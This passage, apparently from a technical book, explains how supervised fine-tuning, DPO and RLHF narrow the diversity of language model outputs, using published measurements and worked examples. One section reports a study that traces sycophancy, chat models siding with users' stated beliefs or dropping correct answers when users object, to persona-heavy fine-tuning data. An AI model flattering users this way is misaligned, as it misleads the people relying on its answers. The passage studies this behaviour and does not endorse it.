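Yang, Li and Holtzman measured branching factors for Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, comparing base models with their chat versions at a smaller size (8 or 13 billion parameters) and at 70 billion. They sampled 50 responses to each prompt at temperature 1, with top-p set to 0.9, which limits each token choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. The tasks were exam questions, news writing, stories, text that had to avoid certain words, and continuations of random strings.

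An exact branching factor requires the probability of every possible response, so the researchers estimated it from samples. For short responses, they computed the entropy at each step of the samples. For long ones, they averaged −ln *p* over the sampled tokens, which approaches the average entropy as the response gets longer. Fifty samples miss rare continuations, so the estimates are lower bounds. The ratio between a base model's value and its chat version's is more reliable than either value alone, and values from families with different tokenizers aren't comparable.

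The chat models' branching factors were two to five times lower overall than the base models'. The difference was greatest at the beginning of a response, where the branching factor could fall from about 12 to about 1.2. Among tasks, the difference was largest for random strings, where the base models' branching factors were about ten times as high as the chat models'. Among the Llama models, post-training had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt. The branching factor also fell in tests on Qwen3-4B and two OLMo 2 models, with the smallest reduction in OLMo 2.

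Branching factors usually fell over the course of a response, in both base and chat models. To find out why, Yang, Li and Holtzman replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then generally declined again. Evidently, the branching factor falls in both kinds of model as more of their own text accumulates in the context, and post-training makes this decline happen at a lower level.

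A narrow distribution makes the sampling settings matter less. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and removing the top-p limit reduced the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model's accuracy on science and mathematics questions by 18.6%, but reduced its chat version's accuracy by only 3.3%. The effect was weaker in smaller models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B lost 31% and the chat version 20%.

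Yang, Li and Holtzman suspect that post-training mostly teaches a model to choose words typical of an assistant, such as "Sure", and that the base model already has narrow continuations for those words. To test this, they had the Llama 3 70B base model write replies, but whenever its most likely token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B chat model supplied one word. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor then fell quickly, though more slowly on exam questions. The test shows that a base model can produce narrow output without changing its weights. It provides weaker evidence that an assistant-style opening is enough, because the chat model could supply a word at any point where the base model's top token had a low probability, and those points contribute most to the entropy.

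The chat model that supplied the words had been through all of Meta's post-training, so the test can't show which stage taught it to use them. Any comparison between a base model and its chat version has this limitation, because it measures only the total change. If diversity falls from 100 to 40, SFT may have removed 60 points and later stages none, or SFT may have removed 80 and preference optimization restored 20.

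### Why a stage's share depends on the order

Checkpoints from the intermediate stages make it possible to measure each stage's effect separately. Yang, Li and Holtzman measured the branching factor of OLMo 2 models on story writing. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it fell by 42.3% during SFT and 20.5% during DPO. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it fell by 14.9% during SFT and 25.6% during DPO. They also tested checkpoints from two open projects, RLHFlow and OpenRLHF. In these, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17. An iterative form of DPO, which collects new preference judgements on the model's latest responses, left the branching factor higher. The story task had only 11 plots, so chance may explain part of the difference between the two OLMo 2 models.

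Such a comparison isolates the change made by one training run, with its own data and settings, from one starting checkpoint. In these lineages, SFT started from a base model, while DPO started from a model that SFT had already narrowed. DPO might have removed much more if it had come first.

Suppose a base model has a diversity score of 100. SFT alone would reduce it to 60, DPO alone to 50, and both together to 40 in either order. If SFT comes first, the checkpoints show a loss of 40 from SFT and 20 from DPO, so SFT looks like the main cause. If DPO comes first, they show a loss of 50 from DPO and only 10 from SFT. The two stages remove some of the same variety, and this method attributes all of that shared loss to whichever stage comes first.

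Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a stage's effect differently. They ask how the final model would have differed if that stage's updates had not happened and the other stages had gone ahead. If γ measures some behavior, θ is the final model and θ₋ₛ is the model that training without stage S would have produced, the effect of the stage is

τₛ = γ(θ) − γ(θ₋ₛ).

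In the example, leaving out SFT would give a final diversity of 50 instead of 40, so SFT's effect is a loss of 10. Leaving out DPO would give 60, so DPO's effect is a loss of 20. These effects add up to only 30 of the total loss of 60, because either stage alone would have removed the other 30.

| Way of counting | Loss due to SFT | Loss due to DPO | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop at each checkpoint, SFT first | 40 | 20 | 60 |
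| Drop at each checkpoint, DPO first | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Average of the two orders | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Effect of leaving the stage out | 10 | 20 | 30 |

All four rows are correct, but they measure different things. The drop at each checkpoint shows when the model lost its variety. A developer deciding whether to skip SFT needs the last row, which shows that doing so would recover only 10. The average adds up to the total but doesn't describe any actual training run.

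Retraining a model without one of its stages takes a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the result. They approximate how each update in the stage affects the final model through the later updates, then add up these effects. They tested the method on tasks such as image classification and toxicity detection, but not on the diversity of generated text. Their first-order approximation may be poor when updates interact strongly, as they would if two stages removed the same variety. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because removing an earlier stage would also change the responses the model later learns from.

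The more direct way to isolate one stage's share is to train the model versions that are missing. Separating the effects of two stages requires four models: the base model, two models trained with only one stage each, and one trained with both. A typical release lacks the model with preference optimization but no SFT. The Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR directly from the base model provide the equivalent version for RLVR.

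### The chat template

An assistant normally receives a prompt inside a chat template, a fixed format that marks the user's and assistant's turns. A base model usually gets the bare prompt, since its training data contained few or no such templates. Researchers who compare the two this way change both the model and the prompt.

Yun and colleagues measured the effect of the prompt alone. They ran five post-trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, each with its full template and with only the instruction, at temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.9. On six tasks, such as answering everyday questions and completing stories, they drew ten responses to each of 512 prompts and measured embedding distances. On the other three, they asked for 1,024 news items, travel suggestions or book recommendations, had GPT-4o label each one, and measured the entropy of the labels.

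The bare instruction gave more diverse output in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one story-completion task, removing the template raised the mean embedding distance from 0.19 to 0.38 for Llama 3 8B's chat version and from 0.39 to 0.56 for Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint. In an example with news headlines, a model wrote about sport, health, politics and other subjects when given the bare instruction, but overwhelmingly about science with the template. Raising the temperature increased diversity much less with the template than without it.

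Tests with intermediate formats showed that the special markers caused only part of the loss in diversity. Replacing them with meaningless markers while keeping the layout helped only modestly. Using "user:" and "assistant:" in ordinary text preserved more diversity than the full template, but much less than the bare instruction. The models seem to respond to several cues that a text is a conversation.

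To test whether training without a template would prevent the problem, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on Tülu 3's SFT data, once with a template and once as plain instructions. They describe the second model as about as diverse as the first with its template removed at test time, which is true for some tasks but not for the story task mentioned above. On that task, the model trained on plain instructions scored 0.40, while the model trained with a template scored 0.36 with the template and 0.47 without it. Some of the narrowing must therefore come from the examples or the training itself.

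The bare instruction also made the fine-tuned model a worse assistant. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 39% to 24% (the base model scored 26%), and its score for following precise instructions fell from 31% to 16% (the base model scored 18%). Removing the template apparently brings back some of the base model's behavior, including its weaknesses. Some of the variety that SFT seems to destroy is still in the weights, but the template suppresses it.

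If the base model gets a bare prompt and the later checkpoints get a template, the drop in score from base to SFT includes the template's effect, while the drop from SFT to DPO does not. This makes SFT look worse. On the story task, the template alone lowered the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint's score by 29%. Running every checkpoint in both formats would show how much the template matters, though no format is equally natural to a base model and an assistant.

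### Other differences between checkpoints

The comparison has to start from the right base model, and the first draft of the text-davinci comparison started from the wrong one. Researchers also have to choose a temperature, and a low one can hide a loss. On science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, Yang, Li and Holtzman measured branching factors of 1.31 for the Llama 3 70B base model and 1.28 for its chat version. The task may explain some of the contrast with the two- to fivefold gap at temperature 1, but lowering the temperature also generally narrows a broad distribution more than an already narrow one.

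Length causes a different error. Branching factors usually fall over the course of a response, so a model that writes at length can have a low average for that reason alone. Khoriaty and colleagues dealt with this by cutting all the responses to a prompt to the same length. They compared the four OLMo 2 7B checkpoints using a score based on how well a separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, could predict one response after reading the other nine. The score is

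D = C × *a*ₙ,

where *a*ₙ is the remaining surprise per byte of text and C is a measure of coherence that keeps gibberish from scoring highly.

| Prompts | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 general requests | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| 39 prompts from NoveltyBench, a diversity benchmark | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

Most of the loss came between the base model and SFT, and RLVR had very little effect. But Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model bare prompts and used templates for the other models, so part of the first drop may come from the format. They excluded 111 of 300 prompts to match lengths. They also limited responses to 100 tokens, so they measured only the part of a response where chat models are narrowest compared with base models. They describe the drop from SFT to DPO as significant on both sets, but their table gives a corrected p-value of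 1.0 on the general requests. This is probably an error in the table, given the size of the effect on 150 prompts.

Some of a base model's variety consists of wrong answers, and a stage that removes only those will still lower most diversity scores.

The training data can also distort a comparison of stages. SFT on another assistant's responses, as in Tülu 3, may pass on behavior that came from that assistant's preference optimization, and the loss would then appear at the SFT checkpoint. Instruction data in pretraining, as in Olmo 3, makes SFT appear less important.

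### Tracing a change to particular data

A stage can mix dozens of datasets, and comparing checkpoints can't separate their effects. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) searched within the stages for the source of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Sycophancy isn't a measure of diversity, but their method could be applied to other behaviors.

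They began with checkpoints from three open lineages: Tülu 3 8B, OLMo 3 7B and SmolLM3 3B, a small model from Hugging Face. One of their three tests describes a user's background and beliefs and asks the model to choose between two positions. The scores show how often it sided with the user:

| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
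| OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Across all three tests and all three models, the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the score after preference optimization. Preference optimization raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Yang, Zehr and colleagues conclude that preference optimization is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

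In Tülu 3, the opinion score rose 12.7 points in SFT and 7.2 in DPO, so DPO accounts for more than a third of the rise across those two stages. The SFT checkpoint had 92% of the score after DPO, but that percentage overstates SFT's share because it includes whatever sycophancy the base model already had. In OLMo 3, the largest rise came from RLVR, which added 11.7 points.

The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of an effect. A second test measured sycophancy as how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. SFT raised SmolLM3's score by 28.9 points, from 24.5% to 53.4%, compared with the checkpoint it started from. That checkpoint came from mid-training, a phase between the base model and SFT that trains on a smaller, selected body of text. The base model scored 65.9%, so SFT appears to have reduced sycophancy if the base model is used as the baseline.

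To trace sycophancy to particular datasets, Yang, Zehr and colleagues looked at the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They took 450 questions with two answers, one agreeing with the user and one not, and averaged the difference between the activations for the two answers. This gave a direction *v* associated with agreement. Adding *v* to the activations made two of the finished models clearly more sycophantic in open-ended replies. In OLMo 3 the increase was only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, well within the margin of error, though subtracting *v* reduced sycophancy.

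They then ran samples of the training data through each model and scored every example *x* by

s(*x*) = (*a*(*x*) − μ) · *v*,

where *a*(*x*) is the example's average activation, μ is the average over all the sampled training data, and *v* has length 1. A positive score means that the example activates the direction more than average. SFT and preference data scored about the same in SmolLM3, preference data scored somewhat higher in OLMo 3, and SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3. But SFT used far more examples: about 7 times as many as preference optimization in Tülu 3, 17 times in OLMo 3 and 43 times in SmolLM3. In all three lineages, the four individual datasets with the highest scores were SFT datasets. Datasets built around fictional personas tended to score high, and drier, more factual ones scored low.

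These scores suggest which datasets to investigate, but they do not measure how much each one changed the model. Counting examples also assumes that the model learns in the same way in both stages, although preference optimization depends on the difference between two responses. In all three lineages the preferred responses scored higher on average, so preference optimization favored the sycophantic direction even where its data was no more sycophantic overall. The method cannot assess the RLVR stage, where OLMo 3's largest rise occurred, because the developers released only prompts and rewards for it.

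Assistants that had been through preference optimization wrote a sizable part of the SFT data, and Yang, Zehr and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect any influence from that source. A firmer test would be to replace the highest-scoring persona datasets with other data, repeat SFT from the same checkpoint, and measure whether the resulting model is less sycophantic.

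## Supervised fine-tuning: the model takes on the spread of its examples

Replacing some of the examples in SFT can change how varied a model's answers are, because SFT uses the same log loss as pretraining on a different body of text. For a prompt *x*, let *p*(*y* | *x*) be how often the people or models that write the examples would give the response *y*, and let *q*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss on a new example is

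−Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) ln *q*(*y* | *x*) = H(*p*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*),

where H(*p*) is the entropy of the example responses and KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*). As in pretraining, only the KL divergence can fall, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. With ample data, SFT therefore reproduces the spread of the examples, whether that is narrow or wide.

In the earlier pet example, fine-tuning on a large set of examples would lower the base model's effective number of answers from 3.4 to about 1.2 if 97% of them suggested a dog. If the examples were divided evenly among the four pets, the number would rise to 4.

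Because of the order of *p* and *q* in the KL divergence, the SFT objective heavily penalizes a model for dropping a minority answer that the examples contain. If an answer makes up 10% of the examples and the model gives it a probability of one in 100,000, the divergence is about 0.83 nats, even if the model keeps the other answers in proportion. If the model instead puts 10% of its probability on answers that never occur in the examples, the divergence is only 0.11 nats. When SFT narrows a model, either the examples were narrow or the training failed to reach the objective's minimum on new prompts.

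### Training on top-rated samples

Developers often keep only the examples that raters liked best, as OpenAI did with the model samples in FeedME. Suppose the samples for a prompt give answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and raters give top marks to 10% of the A answers, 40% of the B answers and 10% of the C answers. The top-rated samples then contain the three answers in the proportions 0.5 × 0.1, 0.3 × 0.4 and 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.05, 0.12 and 0.02. Dividing by their sum, 0.19, gives the distribution that SFT teaches, which is about 0.26, 0.63 and 0.11. If the new model then writes the samples for a second round, the same raters shift the proportions again.

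| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| After one round | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 2.4 |
| After two rounds | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 1.6 |

A third round would bring B to 96%. Imitation alone has made the model give the raters' favorite almost every time, which is easy to mistake for the effect of RLHF.

Selection can at first widen the spread of a model's answers. If the sources gave A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, one round with the same raters would produce 62%, 31% and 8%. If raters give every answer the same chance of top marks, as they might with random numbers, selection doesn't change the proportions.

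### Too few examples

To measure how far a model's spread is from its target's, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use the collision probability, which is the probability that two independent responses to the same prompt match:

C(*p*) = Σ *p*(*y*)².

The collision gap is C(*q*) − C(*p*), the model's collision probability minus the target's. A positive gap means the model repeats itself more than the target does, and a negative gap means it is too varied, or over-dispersed. For the sources in the table, C is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. With those sources as the target, the model after two rounds of selection has a C of 0.77 and a gap of 0.39. A model that chose evenly among the three answers would have a C of 0.33 and a gap of −0.05. If the target is instead the top-rated samples from the second round, the model with 87% on B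 has no gap, because it matches the examples it was trained on.

With few examples, a model can end up narrower than the source they came from. Suppose that the examples include *n* answers to a prompt and the model copies their frequencies exactly. Its collision probability is then, on average,

C(*p*) + (1 − C(*p*)) / *n*.

With ten answers from the sources in the table, this comes to 0.44 instead of 0.38. With one answer it is 1, because the model has seen only one response and always gives it. The frequencies in a small sample match the source's on average, but any one sample is more uneven than its source.

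A model's starting point can also make it more varied than its target. Skobelev and colleagues break the expected gap between the model's repetitiveness and the target's into three parts. The variation between training runs and the square of the average error both make the model more repetitive. The third part makes it more repetitive if the average error favors answers that are already common in the target, and less repetitive if the error favors rarer ones. To measure the parts, they trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities, using 100 different amounts of data. In one language, the models started from random weights, with their probability spread thinly over all tokens. They were too varied after the smallest amount of data but too repetitive after most of the larger amounts. In the other language, the models began with their probability concentrated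 on a few common tokens, and after 500 training sequences their collision probability was about 4.5 times the target's.

Instruction datasets usually have one answer per prompt, but a model can still learn the spread of answers from them because it treats similar prompts alike. For example, a thousand differently worded requests for a pet, each with one answer, together show that spread. Having one answer per prompt is harmful when the model learns to tell the prompts apart and fits each answer separately, which repeated passes over the data encourage. On the first pass, the model has not yet seen the answer to each example, so its loss is a fair estimate of how well it predicts new ones. On later passes, it can lower the loss by memorizing, and the loss on a prompt with one answer is lowest when the model puts all its probability on that answer.

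### More passes, fewer distinct attempts

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, tracked two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, through ten epochs of fine-tuning on 30,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. Many of the problems were rephrasings of one another. On the test problems, the share solved in one attempt (pass@1) kept rising, while the shares solved within 4 and 32 attempts (pass@4 and pass@32) peaked much earlier and then fell.

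To find out why, Dang and colleagues drew 100 solutions from Gemma for each grade-school problem. As training went on, the solutions contained fewer distinct final answers and sequences of arithmetic steps, and their embeddings grew closer together. Most of the probability for a problem ended up on a single line of reasoning. Success rates for individual problems moved toward 0% or 100%, where extra attempts make little difference.

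In one sense the models were only imitating their examples. A mathematics problem has one correct final answer, so the spread of answers in the data is close to zero, and a model that matched it would always be right. But the models became certain faster than they became correct. Dang and colleagues show the same effect in a simple classifier that sorts points into two groups. Once the classifier separates the training points, further training enlarges its weights, which pushes its probabilities toward 0 and 1 on new points too, including those it gets wrong.

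The narrowing was partly reversible. Dang and colleagues averaged the weights of the final checkpoint with those from the end of the first pass. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the final checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. Raising the temperature of the final checkpoint also made its solutions more varied, but less accurate. On a harder set of competition-style problems, choosing among many samples gave 5% to 7% better results with the averaged model. The averaged model also improved faster than either checkpoint when they continued training with reinforcement learning.

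These results don't isolate the effect of repetition, because the later checkpoints had also trained for longer. A comparison with a single pass over ten times as many distinct examples would separate the two. The effect was also weaker in a larger test by Dang and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes on 114,000 mathematics, science and coding questions with answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On 30 competition problems, the number of distinct answers fell, but pass@k never fell. It improved more slowly, while pass@1 rose at a steady rate.

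Repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own output can also narrow its spread, even without a rater. In *Learning by Surprise*, Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024) had language models continue the openings of human documents, fine-tuned the models on the results, and repeated this many times. The models' next-token probabilities concentrated on fewer and fewer tokens. If a model copies the frequencies in ten samples of its own answers each round, the formula above implies that the probability of two answers differing falls by a tenth per round, on average. Ten rounds would raise a collision probability of 0.38 to 0.78, about as much as the two rounds of selection by rating.

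Gambetta and colleagues found that the concentration was worse when they fine-tuned on the documents least surprising to the model. Choosing the most surprising documents slowed the concentration, in some tests as much as using only human text did. This matters for ordinary SFT because a developer who filters for fluent, typical answers is likely to keep the less surprising ones. Gambetta and colleagues also mention that repeated fine-tuning on the same human text can have similar effects, so using human text doesn't fully prevent the problem.

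### Changing only the variety of the examples

The most direct evidence that SFT passes on the spread of its data comes from Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. From SimpleStories, a collection of short synthetic stories labeled by topic and other attributes, they selected sets of about 200,000 stories spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. They trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set, and another language model then labeled the topics of the stories the trained models wrote. The entropy of these topics followed the entropy of the topics in the training set, and the same was true of characters' personas in a similar test. The objective and the approximate number of examples were the same each time, so the difference must come from the data.

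Springer and colleagues also tested a realistic instruction dataset, Tülu 3's SFT data, much of which came from GPT-4o. They pretrained models of three sizes, then trained each on this data. To measure diversity, they sampled stories beginning "Once upon a time", labeled each for eight attributes such as genre, location and main character, and averaged the entropies. For the largest model, the score fell from 8.56 to 6.88. Repetition can't explain the drop, since the model saw the data only once.

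Training on more of these examples reduced diversity further. Across dataset sizes and training settings, models that predicted held-out assistant responses better also wrote less varied stories. A model trained on more examples from a narrow distribution matches that distribution more closely. If the narrowing came only from having too few examples, we would expect more examples to increase diversity.

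Springer and colleagues argue that an instruction dataset teaches two things at once, namely what to write about and how to write it as an assistant. If *z* stands for the choice of content, the distribution of responses is

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *r*(*z* | *x*) *s*(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where *r* gives the probability of each choice and *s* the probability of a particular response once the choice is made. Ordinary SFT replaces both *r* and *s* with those of the examples. Developers mostly want the new *s*, and might prefer to keep the base model's *r*.

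Their method, annotation-anchored training, makes the choice explicit. During pretraining, short tags before each passage describe features such as its topic, setting and characters, so the model learns to write plausible tags and then text to match. In SFT, each example response also has tags, but training ignores the loss on them. The model learns how an assistant writes about a given subject without learning which subjects the examples favor. When it gets a new request, it first writes tags, much as the base model would, and then a response that follows them.

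| Diversity of stories | 0.6B parameters | 1B parameters | 2.5B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored SFT | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same model without tags when it answers | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The largest anchored model kept about 85% of the diversity that ordinary SFT removed. It scored almost the same as the ordinary model on nine reasoning and knowledge tests (an average of 62.3% against 62.4%) and on grade-school mathematics. SFT can therefore teach the form of an assistant's answers without narrowing their content nearly as much. However, the method has to begin in pretraining. When Springer and colleagues applied only the second half of it to an ordinary 1-billion-parameter base model, diversity reached 7.06, not far above ordinary SFT. Some of the preserved variety was also of doubtful value,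 such as a fairy tale that begins with a soaring crime rate and a decline in the medical field.

Another way to widen the examples is to collect them from several models. If one model always suggests a dog and another always suggests a cat, a model fine-tuned on equal numbers of answers from both learns to suggest each half the time. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested this with Dolly, a set of about 15,000 requests with human answers. They replaced the answers with ones from a single Llama model or from four models by different companies, and fine-tuned the 8- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 3.1 on each set. They measured the original model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token) on the fine-tuned models' responses. Low perplexity means the responses are close to what the original model would have written itself.

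For the 8-billion-parameter model, the perplexity of its own responses was 1.30 before fine-tuning. It was 1.26 after training on answers from the same model, 1.38 after training on answers from four models, and 2.68 after training on the human answers. After training on four sources, both Llama models predicted held-out human answers better than they did before fine-tuning or after training on one source.

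Schaffelder and Gatt conclude that mixing sources can reduce collapse. But their single source was always a Llama model, and in the 8-billion-parameter case it was the same model they then trained, so their comparison changes more than the number of sources. When they trained the 70-billion-parameter model on answers from the 8-billion-parameter one, the perplexity rose to 1.27, about the same as with four sources of its own size (1.26). The choice of source apparently matters as well as the number of sources. Perplexity under the original model also measures unfamiliarity more than variety, since a model that always gave the same odd reply would score high. By a direct measure of word overlap, the human answers were more varied, scoring 89 out of 100 compared with 80 for the synthetic answers.

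### Whether SFT narrows a model or widens it

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reached a less favorable conclusion. They fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers that Stanford researchers had generated using text-davinci-003. They then measured Self-BLEU, the overlap in words and phrases between responses to the same prompt. A higher score means less variety. Before this fine-tuning, three of the models (Mistral, OLMo 2 and Pythia) had only been pretrained.

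| Model | Stories, before SFT | Stories, after | Short prompts, before SFT | Short prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 45.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 44.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 17.6 | 46.6 |

Klypa and Cherednichenko take this as evidence that a loss of diversity is inherent in standard SFT. The scores after training fit a more specific explanation, that the models were converging on the spread of a shared dataset. On stories, the six models started between 9.3 and 24.9 and all finished between 22.3 and 24.8. On short prompts, all but Pythia finished within about two points of one another. Convergence would also explain the one exception to the narrowing, Qwen3 on stories, which began at 24.9 and became slightly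 more varied. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute that result to Qwen3's earlier post-training, which made it try to reason step by step before writing a story. Both explanations may be right, because the reasoning habit could be why Qwen3 began with so much overlap.

They think the narrowing happens because ordinary SFT neglects rare patterns in the examples and makes the model forget what it learned in pretraining. To test this, they tried other losses. Focal loss gives more weight to tokens the model finds hard to predict. Another loss, GEM, is meant to limit forgetting, and they prove it is equivalent to applying the usual log loss to a sharpened copy of the model's distribution. Combining the two reduced the overlap on stories to between 10.8 and 12.7, close to that of most of the base models, and lowered the quality ratings by only 0.1 to 0.3 points out of 5.

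The combined loss is useful, but its success is weak evidence for their diagnosis, because these losses make a model spread probability more evenly than its examples do even when it hasn't neglected or forgotten anything. Suppose 80% of the example answers are "yes" and 20% are "no", and GEM's sharpening squares the model's probabilities before rescaling them. The sharpened copy matches the examples when the model itself gives "yes" 67% and "no" 33%. The extra variety may therefore come from losses that deliberately overshoot the spread of the examples and happen to offset the narrowness of the data.

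Skobelev and colleagues chose examples with a wide spread and got the opposite result from SFT. They took four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families and fine-tuned them on individual people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a question with listed options. Before fine-tuning, three of the models gave answers that were much too uniform. Two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from two people in the same group. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to the human rate.

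After roughly 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human collision probability on all three surveys. Post-training had already shaped these models, so SFT here restored a spread that they lacked at the start. With fewer examples, SFT narrowed the spread in one case. Qwen3.5-2B's collision probability on the US General Social Survey began almost exactly at the human level, then rose to 2.2 times that level before coming back down.

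A model can match the collision probability of its sources without giving the right answers in the right proportions. For example, a model that gave the answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would have the same collision probability as sources with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the surveys, the proportions improved too. For a typical question and group, the share of probability on the wrong options fell from between 32% and 76% to between 6% and 11%. The fit was looser for respondents whose answers the models had never seen, partly because each group had so few of them. These checks held out respondents but reused the same questions, so they are weak evidence of whether the models had learned how opinion divides on new subjects.

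Skobelev and colleagues had the same four models write 32 Python programs for each of about 2,600 problems and compared the programs' structure with that of human solutions. Before fine-tuning, the two Gemma models' programs varied less than the human solutions, and the two Qwen models' programs varied more. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models toward the human level of diversity. For the Qwen models this was a decrease, which would have looked like damage if they had been compared only with their starting checkpoints.

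So SFT destroys spread when the examples are narrower than the starting model, and restores it when they are wider and there are enough of them. Skobelev and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong the result can be:

|C(*q*) − C(*p*)| ≤ √KL(*p* ‖ *q*).

A model that predicts its target nearly perfectly can't be much more or less repetitive than the target. This guarantee is useful for a one-token survey answer but not for a story, because the divergence adds up over the whole response. An error of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens. The limit on the collision gap, which is the difference between the model's and the target's chances of giving the same response twice, is then 1.4. That limit rules nothing out, because the gap can't exceed 1.

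Surveys also provide an obvious distribution for the model to match, since thousands of people answered the same questions. A typical fine-tuning dataset contains only one polished reply, often written by another assistant, to a request such as "write me a story", and it doesn't show how many other stories would have worked as well.

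## Preference optimization: what RLHF and DPO remove after supervised fine-tuning

Preference data also doesn't show how many different stories would have worked. A comparison records only which of two responses is better, so a model that tells every user the same excellent story can get the top score every time, just as a model that always answers 97 can. Only the penalty for departing from the SFT checkpoint favors variety in the RLHF objective, and how much variety it preserves depends on how strong the penalty is.

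### The distribution that RLHF aims for

For a given prompt, let *q*₀(*y*) be the reference model's probability for a response *y*, *q*(*y*) the new model's probability, and *r*(*y*) the reward. RLHF tries to maximize

Σ *q*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β KL(*q* ‖ *q*₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best *q*, define

*q**(*y*) = *q*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes these probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = β ln(*q**(*y*)/*q*₀(*y*)) + β ln Z. Putting this in place of the reward turns the objective into

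β ln Z − β KL(*q* ‖ *q**).

Since β ln Z doesn't depend on *q* and a KL divergence is never negative, the objective is highest when *q* equals *q**. The ideal RLHF model therefore multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the SFT checkpoint gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 2 and 1.

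| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 2.6 |
| Optimum at β = 0.2 | 0.011 | 0.985 | 0.004 | 1.1 |

Only the ratio of the rewards to β matters, so multiplying every reward by five has the same effect as dividing β by five. At a β of about 0.72, the optimum is 26%, 63% and 11%, which matches the result of one round of fine-tuning on top-rated samples in the earlier example. Halving that β gives the result of two rounds. Imitation and reinforcement learning can therefore produce the same distribution, because both can multiply the odds of B over A by the same factor.

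The optimal policy also exaggerates majority preferences. In the standard model of preference judgements, if B's reward is 1 higher than A's, 73% of raters prefer B. At β = 0.2, the model gives A about 1% of the time, although 27% of raters prefer it.

Many researchers blame the narrowing on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. SFT minimizes a divergence with the data first, which penalizes the model heavily for dropping an answer. RLHF in effect minimizes KL(*q* ‖ *q**), with the model *q* before the target *q**, which penalizes this much less. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the shape of the target matters more. With commonly used settings, the target is concentrated on a few responses, so a model that optimizes the objective perfectly still collapses. Reversing the order of the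 distributions in the penalty changes the target but doesn't necessarily make it more varied.

The target's shape follows from the relative probability of any two responses:

*q**(*y*₁)/*q**(*y*₂) = (*q*₀(*y*₁)/*q*₀(*y*₂)) × exp((*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂))/β).

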